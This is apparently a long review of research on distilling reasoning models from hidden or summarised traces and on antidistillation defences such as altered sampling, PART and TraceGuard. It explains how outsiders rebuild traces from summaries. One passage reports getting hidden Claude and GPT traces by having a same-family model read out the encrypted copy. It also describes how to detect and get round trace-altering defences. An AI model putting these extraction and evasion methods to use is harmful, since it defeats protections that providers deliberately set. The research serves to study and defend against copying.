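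This is less than 1 exactly when $t(2t^2 - t + 1) > 0$. The quadratic in the brackets has no real roots and is always positive, so the proof is complete. Students learn something from seeing a model abandon a bad approach, but R1 may do it too often. Li, Xi and colleagues improved their students just by removing the R1 traces that branched most.

The other reason is that the reconstruction may be more familiar to the student. Yang, Lai and colleagues (*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, 2026) trained five students on traces from 11 teachers and found that the best teacher was often not the strongest. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.3% on four maths tests after training on R1's traces, but 52.0% after training on those of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller and weaker model. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports similar problems with long traces and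 large teachers, especially for students with little knowledge of the subject.

To predict which traces suit a student, Yang and colleagues look at the probability $p_k$ that the untrained student gives to each token $k$ of a trace, and at the token's rank among all the tokens the student considered at that point. They then calculate

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}_k}{\sum_k -\ln p_k}$$

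where RSR stands for rank-surprisal ratio, and lower is better. Three imaginary traces, each made up of only one kind of token, show how it works:

| The student's view of every token | Probability | Rank | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would have written this anyway | 0.9 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Unexpected, but near the top of its list | 0.1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Foreign | 0.001 | 50 | 7.2 |

The first trace contains nothing new for the students to learn, and the third is too unfamiliar for them to learn from. The ratio's rank correlation with scores after training averaged 0.86 across the students.

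Familiar phrasing could help explain Zhang and colleagues' results, because the rebuilt traces used to train Qwen came from a model that had started as Qwen. With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher and R1 as the surrogate, Qwen did at least as well on maths and science tests with the rebuilt traces as with R1's own, while Llama did worse on both. We would expect this difference if Qwen was partly learning from its own phrasing. Zhang and colleagues didn't build an inversion model from Llama to test this.

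Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, made more deliberate use of the student's own phrasing. Their student, Qwen3-8B, first tried to answer questions that require combining facts from several documents. A second model corrected its drafts, and the researchers kept the versions that best helped an unchanged copy of the student find the right answer. After training on these, the student correctly answered 58.4% of new questions of the same kind, compared with 56.2% after training on answers alone and 34.2% before training. The advantage over answers alone was much larger on a related test the student had not trained for, where the corrected drafts raised its score from 51.6% to 68.6% and answers alone lowered it to 47.9%.

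### When knowing the answer spoils the trace

Other experiments suggest that a model should not be given the answer when it writes a trace. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write two traces for each of 935 maths problems. They gave it only the problem for one trace, and for the other they added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. They then discarded traces with wrong answers and trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces.

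Before this training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH500. The copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1%, and the copy trained on traces written with the answer scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. The gap was between 9 and 10 points on two programming tests, although every program in the training set had passed its tests. There was no gap on multiple-choice questions, which need little derivation.

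When the model could see the answer, it tended to state it and then justify it. In 47% of those traces, the answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of the others. A student that learns this habit will struggle with a new problem, where it isn't given the answer. Lee and colleagues took the 438 traces that stated the answer early and deleted the line where it first appeared, usually about 1.4% of the text. The student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%.

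Two differences may explain why this seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' results. First, Lee and colleagues found that the request did more harm than the answer. When they showed the answer but asked the model to derive the result first, the loss on MATH500 shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3, and with two more neutral requests it was about one point. Second, Zhang and colleagues' inversion model learned from traces the surrogate wrote before it knew the answer, so it had many examples of real derivation to imitate. No one has compared the two kinds of trace on the same problems.

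Their students also had more room to improve than Qwen3-8B, which was already close to a perfect score on MATH500, so poor traces could only lower its score. In the same study, a weaker model that started at 79.6% rose to 82.4% using traces written from a known answer and to 89.7% using traces written without it. In that comparison, writing the traces from a known answer removed most, but not all, of the student's gain.

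An obvious remedy is to tell the model to keep the answer to itself until the end. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that this doesn't work. They measured how much a trace $R$ depends on the answer $A$ by comparing the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without it:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t} \Big[ H(\,\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\,\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t}) \Big]$$

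Here $Q$ is the question and $H$ is the entropy, which is high when many tokens seem about equally likely. Suppose a trace never mentions 5050, but knowing that the total is 5050 makes every line much easier to predict. The answer is then influencing the trace, even though a text search for 5050 would not detect it.

With no special instruction, the traces scored 47.5 on a rescaled version of this measure. When the model had to hide the answer, it used slightly fewer of the answer's words, but the score rose to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep thinking of it. The score fell to 33.3 when the model first wrote an abstract outline that included steps such as planning, inference and checking but no results.

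With Qwen3-8B as the student, the outline also gave better results, but hiding the answer made little difference. The model solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems before training and 33.3% after training on the ordinary backward traces. Hiding the answer raised the score after training to 35.0%, and using the outline raised it to 40.0%. When the researchers first trained a model to write such outlines, the score was 44.2%. Training on any of these traces therefore made the student much worse at this test, partly because the training questions came from general chatbot conversations and contained little competition maths.

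### RECAST, which uses only the answer

*RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that is simpler than Trace Inversion because it needs no surrogate or trained inversion model. A general-purpose model reads the question and the teacher's complete answer and writes a first-person trace in five stages, from understanding the problem to checking the result. A second model then removes remarks about the task itself and any early statement of the answer.

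RECAST therefore combines a ban on revealing the answer, which did not help Peng and colleagues, with a fixed sequence of stages a little like their outline. Wang and colleagues did not train a student model on the result and claim no improvement on any test, so we don't know whether it is good training material.

RECAST's only measured trial was a single MATH500 problem with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the teacher. The software required the reconstructed trace to be at least as long as Claude's visible answer, which was about 938 tokens. The trace was 1,297 tokens, only 38% longer. Claude's hidden reasoning can be much longer, since in another trial it used 9,949 tokens and returned only an answer. Zhang and colleagues used instructions alone to get traces from Qwen that were about as long as the reconstruction, and found such traces a poor match for real ones. A stronger model may write better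 traces, but so far RECAST shows only that a program can produce a plausible trace from an answer.

### TraceForge, which writes in the student's style

TraceForge, also from October 2026, is an attempt to make rebuilt traces as familiar to the student as possible. This may do more than make the wording easier. According to *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), small differences in style build up over a long trace until the student is continuing from text unlike anything it trained on.

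In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator to restore the reasoning removed from 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from the student's family. Wang also trained a critic to tell real Qwen traces from the generator's. The two models then trained against each other for five rounds, with the generator learning to write traces that the critic would accept. Wang asked GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to rate how likely each trace was to be genuine, which doesn't test whether its reasoning is correct. Real traces averaged 0.66, and the generator's rose from 0.54 to 0.68.

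The generator then wrote traces for other teachers' answers. The student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and each training set had 5,000 examples based on the same recordings of Claude Fable 5 working as a coding agent.

| Reasoning | Answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| TraceForge | Fable 5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |
| Trace Inversion | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7 | 6.6 |
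| TraceForge | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.2 | 60.1 |

MBPP+ is another set of short programming tasks. On three tests of general knowledge and reading, the five students scored within 1.6 points of one another.

Wang concludes that students learned more from the rebuilt traces than from Fable 5's own. But Anthropic has returned summaries instead of raw traces since the Claude 4 models, so the reasoning in those public recordings was probably already summarised. Hwang and colleagues found that students learn much less from rewritten traces than from originals. The first two rows may therefore compare a reconstruction with a summary, which is much easier to outperform than a raw trace.

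The scores are also unstable. Wang trained each student once, and the one that learned from Fable 5's reasoning went from 66.5% on HumanEval+ to 33.5% and back to 64.6% during training. With swings that large, a lead of 3.7 points, or six problems, means little. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held all five times Wang tested the students, though its size varied between 2 and 15 points. Wang reports no score for the untrained student, so readers can't tell how much any of these training sets helped. Wang's paper also advertises a service that supplies traces of this kind.

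Similar caution applies to the very low scores for Trace Inversion, because that student had reached 22.0% and 42.6% earlier in training, before it began to repeat itself endlessly. Zhang and colleagues also had poor results with code, but none of their students collapsed like this after training on rebuilt traces. Their questions were self-contained, while Wang's examples came from long sessions with files and tools, which may be harder for the method.

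Wang suspects that TraceForge works because its style is familiar to the student. Style can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3.8-Max's own traces are in the same style and the student trained on them did far worse. The second and third rows of the table differ mainly in whose answers the student was trained on, and they are 21 points apart on HumanEval+ and 35 on MBPP+. In coding sessions the answers include the code itself, so they reveal a good deal about the method. If the result holds up in repeated runs, much of the benefit came from Fable 5's answers, which Anthropic has to show its customers.

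## Does withholding the full trace still matter after further training?

Most experiments so far tested students right after training on traces or fragments. A company that wanted a competitive model would probably go on to reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did when it built R1. Two studies from late 2026 tested students after both stages, and their results conflict. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap between students trained on full traces and those trained on traces rebuilt from summaries. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, the students trained on full traces stayed ahead.

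### Rebuilt traces before and after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues started with open models so that they had the full traces for comparison. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths with reinforcement learning, and the student was the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. Another Qwen model condensed each of the teacher's roughly 8,000 solutions into a list of short steps. A small Llama model, which they call the expander, then wrote each list out as a full solution. The expander followed instructions and needed no training, unlike Zhang and colleagues' inversion model.

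The summaries revealed a good deal of the reasoning. One problem is to find the remainder when $(x^2 - 1)(x^4 - 1)$ is divided by $x^2 + x + 1$. The summary lists the divisor's two complex roots, the value of the product at each root (3 both times) and the conclusion that the remainder is 3, so the expander only had to fill in the algebra.

The table gives the student's scores in percent. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and the other two tests of harder competition problems.

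| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Expanded summaries | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Expanded summaries, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

On the two harder tests, the student trained on full traces led the student trained on expanded summaries by an average of 2.7 points before reinforcement learning, but had no lead afterwards. Both finished more than five points above a student trained only with reinforcement learning, so distillation had helped, and the expanded summaries had helped as much as the full traces.

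On GSM8K, however, the gap grew from 9.4 points to 12.0, and the student trained on expanded summaries scored lower than the one with no distillation. Relative to reinforcement learning alone, expanded summaries retained about 105% of the gain on the two harder tests but only 39% on the average of all three. Javaheri and colleagues leave GSM8K out of their main comparison because an attacker would mostly want help with hard problems. That is a fair reason, but the gap closed only on the harder tests.

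Both students also went through a second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, with harder questions. The student trained on expanded summaries caught up on GSM8K (49.0% against 48.4%) but fell about two points behind on the harder tests.

In one further check, the expander wrote solutions without seeing any summaries. Training on those solutions added nothing to what reinforcement learning achieved alone on hard problems, so the useful information came from the teacher. The expander didn't see the teacher's answers either, so this check doesn't separate the value of the steps from the value of a correct answer. In a second check, a student trained directly on the summaries improved at first, but after reinforcement learning it was no better than a student that had skipped distillation.

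### How reinforcement learning can make up for a worse start

An ordinary test score is the chance that a model solves a problem at the first attempt. Researchers also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Reinforcement learning depends on this second number. As in DeepSeek's training, suppose the student makes 16 attempts at a question and learns nothing if all of them fail. Here are three imaginary students facing the same hard question:

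| Distillation beforehand | Chance of success per attempt | Chance that at least one of 16 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Expanded summaries | 5% | 56% |
| Full traces | 10% | 81% |

Before reinforcement learning, the student distilled from full traces has a 10% success rate, twice the 5% rate of the student distilled from expanded summaries. But if the training returns to the question ten times, both students are almost certain to find a right answer at least once, even if nothing else improves in the meantime. The training can then make that answer more and more likely, so the initial difference between them no longer matters. The student without distillation starts at 0.1% and has only a 15% chance of ever finding a right answer, so the difference between 0.1% and 5% still matters a great deal.

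By the same reasoning, further training won't close the gap on any problem that a student sometimes solves after learning from full traces but almost never solves after learning from rebuilt ones.

Javaheri and colleagues measured pass@k with 256 attempts per question and found the pattern this explanation needs. Reinforcement learning raised first-attempt scores more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more when $k$ was large. They trace the contrast to what each method penalises. On average, distillation lowers

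$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_y p_T(y) \ln \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

where $p_T(y)$ and $p_S(y)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to a solution $y$. If the teacher uses two methods equally often and the student uses one of them 99% of the time, the sum is about 1.6, and it falls to zero only when the student uses both equally. Reinforcement learning rewards any right answer, so a student that has dropped one of two working methods loses nothing. Distillation therefore keeps more approaches available for problems where the favourite fails. Javaheri and colleagues call this explanation speculative.

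How much distillation adds depends heavily on the student. These are average scores on the same three tests after training on full traces, reinforcement learning or both:

| Student | Full traces only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
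| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

Training the Qwen students on full traces before reinforcement learning raised their scores by at most 1.3 points over reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues found that it made no difference whether these students had first trained on full traces, expanded summaries or nothing. Two other small models, Gemma-2B and Falcon3-3B, were too weak for the expansion method to work. The evidence that expanded summaries can replace full traces therefore comes from one student, Llama-3.2-3B.

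Other work also supports the idea that distillation prepares a model for reinforcement learning. *OPDSearch+* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that learned to answer questions using a search engine. Reinforcement learning produced better results after a stage of distillation than it did alone.

### Claude, GPT and Gemini as teachers

Javaheri and colleagues then used three commercial teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, with the same Llama student. They collected the summaries and answers that any customer can get, then had the expander merge them into a uniform list of steps and expand the list as before. For Claude and GPT they also obtained the hidden traces, by getting another model from the same family to read out the encrypted copy. Google had already blocked this method, so they had no full traces from Gemini.

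The table shows how the student did with full traces, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Teacher | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5 → 45.8 | 12.8 → 22.8 | 12.0 → 18.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.0 → 47.2 | 12.3 → 21.9 | 12.4 → 17.2 |
| Qwen (14 billion parameters) | 33.4 → 48.7 | 13.7 → 23.6 | 12.4 → 19.4 |
| No teacher | 0.8 → 40.7 | 3.1 → 17.3 | 2.6 → 14.8 |

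Javaheri and colleagues report that, after reinforcement learning, students trained on expanded summaries did about as well as those trained on the full traces, though they plot these results instead of listing them. On GSM8K, students trained on Claude's expanded summaries did better than those trained on its full traces, while GPT-5 mini's summaries led to slightly worse results than its full traces. They infer from the results for the other teachers that the method would probably work for Gemini.

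Full traces added little in this experiment. On the two harder tests, Claude's traces added 4.7 points to the score from reinforcement learning alone, and GPT-5 mini's added 3.5. Traces from the open Qwen model added 5.5, so an outsider who could run that model had nothing to gain from copying Claude or GPT-5 mini. With gains this small, the experiment could show only a small disadvantage from using summaries instead of full traces.

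The questions were also easy for the teachers. Claude's hidden traces had a median length of only 175 tokens, whereas R1's usually run to thousands. One question asks in how many orders someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas over a week. GPT-5 mini's visible answer computes

$$\frac{7!}{3!\,2!\,2!} = 210$$

and then confirms it by choosing the days for each fruit. Whatever the hidden trace contained, a student would hardly need it. The results show that an expander can replace a short trace for a question of moderate difficulty. They say much less about the long traces that providers most want to protect.

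### Altered traces after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues ran a similar test on antidistillation sampling, a defence that changes the teacher's choice of words so that students learn less from its traces. The defence also makes the teacher less accurate. They tried three strengths of it with one student and two with another. The scores are averages over the same three tests, and RL stands for reinforcement learning.

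| Traces used | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | After RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, teacher 10% less accurate | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher 30% less accurate | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Altered, teacher 86% less accurate | 13.1 | 34.3 | not tested | not tested |

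(The untrained Llama scores higher here than in the first experiment, probably because of a different prompt.)

With the Qwen student, the defence seemed to work until reinforcement learning began. Afterwards, the students trained on mildly altered traces did as well as the one trained on unaltered traces, and Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a test without reinforcement learning can give a false sense of security. But unaltered traces raised this student's final score by only 0.3 points, so there was almost no gain for the defence to prevent. The Minerva Math results support their conclusion better, because unaltered traces raised the final score there from 36.9% to 39.4%, and the mildly altered ones still gave 39.3% and 39.2%.

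Llama gave the opposite result. After reinforcement learning, it scored 3.6 points higher with unaltered traces than with no traces, and two to three points lower with altered traces than with none. The defence therefore still worked for the student that had more to gain from the traces. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may just have had a worse teacher, and they doubt that any provider would accept a 10% loss of accuracy. Both points may be right, but neither shows that reinforcement learning undid the defence for this student.

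### OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI used much harder material, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The teacher was a model in the class of Astra, OpenAI's strongest line, and it worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same starting model, one on the summaries that users see and the other on the full traces, and then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. It tested them on two security benchmarks, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components.

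| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

The student trained on full traces led throughout, but reinforcement learning affected the gap differently on the two tests. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries scored almost nothing before reinforcement learning but reached 80% of the full-trace student's score afterward. Testing only before reinforcement learning would have made summaries look nearly worthless on that benchmark.

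These scores come from the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% and the other student scored 13.6%.

The account in 日本時事新聞 gives no score for the starting model or for reinforcement learning alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain was retained or how much of the 26.2% and 30.6% came from the summaries. It also omits the number of test problems, which is needed to judge the noise. OpenAI concludes that protecting exact traces limits how much capability others can copy, and says it will test other student models and training methods. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it also published the low-budget result, which doesn't support it.

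### What could explain the difference

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they trained their students on different material. OpenAI seems to have used the summaries as they were, while Javaheri and colleagues expanded theirs first. When Javaheri and colleagues used unexpanded summaries, the benefit was gone after reinforcement learning, which fits OpenAI's result. A determined outsider would expand the summaries, since doing so takes few resources, so OpenAI's figures may overstate how much protection hiding the trace provides.

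Summaries can also be useful without expansion if the student doesn't have to imitate them as though they were traces. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students to copy a teacher's actions while leaving the reasoning section empty. They put a short summary of the teacher's reasoning after that section and added a penalty that kept the student close to its original behaviour. When the trained student was free to reason again, it did so in its own style but acted more like the teacher. With an open Qwen teacher, training on actions alone raised Qwen3-4B's success on AppWorld, a test of tasks in simulated everyday apps, from 7% to 18%, and adding the summaries raised it to 35%.

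Kopiczko and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that summaries help with maths but are useless for code. The other studies could suggest that split, because Javaheri and colleagues tested only maths, OpenAI tested security skills after training on code, and Zhang and colleagues' rebuilt traces hardly helped with programming. But when Kopiczko and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with hidden traces, training on its visible outputs and summaries raised the same student's AppWorld success from 7% to 48%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the student had solved 3% of the problems before training and solved 28% afterwards. These figures don't rule out that full traces would have done better.

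The length of the reasoning may matter more than the subject. Javaheri and colleagues' students could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer, and the teachers' traces were short. OpenAI's full traces had an advantage when the student could reason for hundreds of thousands of tokens, but not when it was limited to 16,000. Perhaps the full traces taught the student to investigate at length, which is useless or even harmful if the student runs out of tokens before it finishes. Jia and colleagues' results on GPQA-Diamond hinted at the same problem. If this is right, expanded summaries may also fail on long tasks, because a weak expander can write out the algebra between two given steps but can't easily invent the dozens of failed attempts behind a working exploit.

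Student size could have a similar effect. Javaheri and colleagues only had enough computing power to run reinforcement learning on students with up to 3 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues' smallest students gained little even from complete texts. A student that can't learn what a full trace adds will do equally well with a substitute. When Javaheri and colleagues collected longer traces from Claude at its maximum effort, at about 2.6 times the cost, the Llama student improved only marginally. The size of OpenAI's student is unknown, but it managed tasks far beyond a model like Llama-3.2-3B.

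The amount of reinforcement learning is the weakest explanation. OpenAI used little, and the student trained on summaries might have caught up with more. But the gap on ExploitBench was growing, and Javaheri and colleagues' second round of training produced a small gap on hard problems, where there had been none after the first. According to the pass@k argument, extra training helps only with problems the student already solves sometimes.

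OpenAI could resolve most of this by adding two students to its experiment, one trained on expanded summaries and one given only reinforcement learning. If the first caught up with the full-trace student at the largest budget, the lead OpenAI reported would be due to its use of raw summaries, and hiding the trace would add little to an attacker's work beyond expanding the summaries. If it stayed behind, the use of raw summaries would not explain the lead, and OpenAI could train the same four students on maths problems that need equally long traces. A gap there would suggest that the lead depends on trace length rather than subject, and no gap would suggest the reverse. OpenAI would need to report pass@k as well as first-attempt scores, since a student that never solves a problem in hundreds of attempts is unlikely to learn it from more reinforcement learning.

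## Can a visible trace be altered so that people can follow it but models learn little from it?

Summarizing a trace hides useful detail from paying customers as well as from copiers. Several research groups have therefore tried to produce full traces that people can read but that make poor training material, an approach known as antidistillation. An altered trace succeeds only if a student model learns much less from it, the teacher model's answers stay correct, and people can still follow the reasoning. Researchers have measured the effects on student learning and teacher accuracy far more carefully than the effect on readers.

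### Changing the teacher's choice of words

Antidistillation sampling works while the teacher is writing. The teacher normally draws each next token $v$ with probability $p_T(v)$. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed the probabilities to

$$\tilde{p}(v) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\left( \frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau} + \lambda \, \Delta(v) \right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new term is $\lambda \Delta(v)$, where $\Delta(v)$ estimates how much worse a student would become by training on $v$. The provider chooses $\lambda$, which sets the term's strength.

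The provider doesn't know which student an outsider will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. Training the stand-in on every candidate token and testing it each time would take far too long. Instead, the provider calculates once the direction $g$ in which the stand-in's parameters $\theta$ would have to move for its error on a set of problems to rise fastest. It keeps a second copy of the stand-in, moved a small distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, and compares the two:

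$$\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p_{\theta + \epsilon g}(v) - \log p_{\theta}(v)}{\epsilon}$$

If the worsened copy assigns a token a higher probability than the stand-in does, training on that token would push the stand-in towards the worsened copy. For small steps, the two effects are exactly proportional. The defence therefore needs two extra runs of the small model per token.

Suppose the teacher is adding the numbers from 1 to 100 and has written "Now I will". It gives "pair" a probability of 70% and "add" (one at a time) 30%. With invented values of $\Delta$, −2 for "pair" and +3 for "add", and a temperature of 1, the probabilities change as follows:

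| Strength $\lambda$ | "pair" | "add" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 84% |

Either word can lead to 5050, so the teacher may still reach the right answer while the student is trained on the worse method more often. But the formula doesn't limit how unlikely a chosen word may be. If we add a nonsense word that the teacher gives a probability of 1 in 100,000, with a $\Delta$ of +30, its probability is only 0.4% at a strength of 0.2 but 95% at 0.5.

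Savani and colleagues used a small model distilled from R1 as the teacher, a Qwen model as the stand-in and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, so the student came from a different family than the stand-in. They compared their method, antidistillation sampling, with raising the temperature, which also spoils traces by making the words more random. Raising the temperature pushed the student below its untrained score only when the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%, while antidistillation sampling did so with the teacher still solving 70% of the problems.

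A fall to 70% is still a large loss of accuracy. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* that the same teacher solved 88.8% of GSM8K problems with no defence. The traces also got worse. Savani and colleagues print one from a setting where the teacher's accuracy was 82.0%, and it reads normally apart from an arithmetic slip and a stray word or two. Another, from a setting with 70.8% accuracy, repeats the word "fiber" and then apologises for being unable to help with "painting charges", and the correct solution appears only in the answer section. So at roughly the strength that cancelled the student's gain, a reader might get nothing from the trace.

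*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues for this reason that tests of a defence should measure fluency as well as accuracy. Zico Kolter, who helped develop antidistillation sampling, said in a talk of the same name that the method was "not a practical approach yet by any means". It also failed against one of the two student models that Javaheri and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, which Libon and colleagues have since used in stronger tests of such defences.

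### Putting conclusions before their derivations

PART leaves the teacher alone and edits the finished trace. In Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, a language model first removes self-talk such as "hmm" and "wait", and then moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it. An invented trace for the sum of 1 to 100 would change like this:

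| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Hmm, let me try pairs. 1 + 100 = 101, and 2 + 99 = 101 as well. Wait, how many pairs are there? 100 / 2 = 50. So the total is 50 × 101 = 5050. | The total is 50 × 101 = 5050. Every pair makes 101, since 1 + 100 = 101 and 2 + 99 = 101. There are 50 pairs, since 100 / 2 = 50. |

In one of the real examples, "But wait, let me verify this again to be sure" became "Verification is necessary to ensure accuracy".

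Ding and colleagues removed the self-talk because student models predict it poorly. In supervised fine-tuning, a token changes the student more if the student had given it a low probability. With only two possible tokens, the adjustment to the student's scores is about ten times as large when the right token had a probability of 1% as when it had 90%. Words like "wait" kept a low probability throughout training, so they had an outsized influence on the student.

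However, a large influence isn't necessarily a useful one. Li and colleagues' student lost only about three points when they removed all such words. The new order is a more likely reason for a student to learn less from the altered trace. People are used to reading a theorem before its proof, but a student trained on this trace has to predict 5050 before any of the working appears. Lee and colleagues found that traces which stated the answer early were much worse to learn from. Ding and colleagues produce this effect on purpose, but they tested the two changes only together.

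They trained students on about 17,000 original traces and on the altered versions of the same traces. Scores are percentages.

| Student | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, altered | MATH500, original | MATH500, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 8.8 | 72.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.7 | 22.1 | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.0 | 12.3 | 83.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.8 | 25.8 | 90.6 | 82.3 |
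| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.17 | 46.88 | 92.7 | 89.7 |

All five students did worse with the altered traces, and these scores are steadier than most because each student attempted every AIME problem 16 times. But the largest student still scored 46.88% with altered traces, so an outsider using it would have lost little. Ding and colleagues don't report its score before training, but Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% for the instruction-trained version of the same model. From that baseline, the altered traces gave about 73% of the gain from the originals. From a baseline of zero, they gave 87%. An outsider could also compensate by using a bigger student, since the 32-billion-parameter model learned more from altered traces than the 14-billion-parameter model did from originals.

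PART protected better against smaller students. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.9% on MATH500 after training on altered traces, and Zhang and colleagues measured 71.2% for the same model without further training. The two groups tested the model differently, but it probably learned almost nothing from the altered traces that helped on MATH500.

PART doesn't change the final answers, and if a model with 1.5 billion parameters does the editing, the provider needs only about 4% more computation than for running R1 alone. Ding and colleagues also asked 31 people to compare pairs of traces. Most found PART's versions about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries. This is better evidence about readers than there is for any of the other defences, but the participants judged how much information a trace seemed to contain, and nobody tested whether they could follow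 the argument or find a mistake in it.

A provider that now shows summaries would also need to know whether student models learn more from PART's traces than from the summaries. Ding and colleagues compared the two only for readers. When Hwang and colleagues trained the instruction-trained version of the largest student on condensed traces from Claude, it gained only about a third as much as it did from full traces, which suggests that switching from summaries to PART would make copying easier.

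### Deleting the sentences where the reasoning turns

*Protecting the Trace* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceGuard, which changes much less of the text. It relies on earlier findings that a few sentences in a trace, called thought anchors, have an outsized effect on the answer. Most anchors set a plan or express doubt, and the calculations between them follow almost automatically. Finding the anchors exactly takes a lot of computing, so TraceGuard instead deletes sentences that begin with words like "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively", up to a fixed number per trace.

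Hartman and colleagues wanted few changes because an outsider who notices a defence can work around it. They analysed a simple case in which the provider adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the teacher's scores at $k$ tokens. If the tokens are independent, the expected divergence between the altered and original probabilities is at most

$$\frac{k \sigma^2}{2}$$

With a variance of 0.25, the limit is 1.25 for 10 altered tokens and 12.5 for 100. Altering fewer tokens leaves less statistical evidence. In practice, noise worked badly. Large amounts produced obvious mistakes, such as "bullets need to make sure" in place of "I need to make sure", and small amounts often left the word unchanged. Deleting whole sentences avoids this problem, but the limit doesn't apply to deletions.

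TraceGuard's changes may be easier to notice than the theory implies. PART also removes words like "Wait", reducing their share of the text from 2.9% to 0.4%, and Ding and colleagues found that simply counting these words could identify altered traces with an F1 score of 0.93. An outsider who knew how often a reasoning model usually writes "Wait" could run the same count on TraceGuard's output. Deletions can also confuse readers. If a trace pairs 1 with 2, continues with "Wait, the pairs have to be equal" and then starts again with 1 and 100, removing the middle sentence leaves the false start unexplained.

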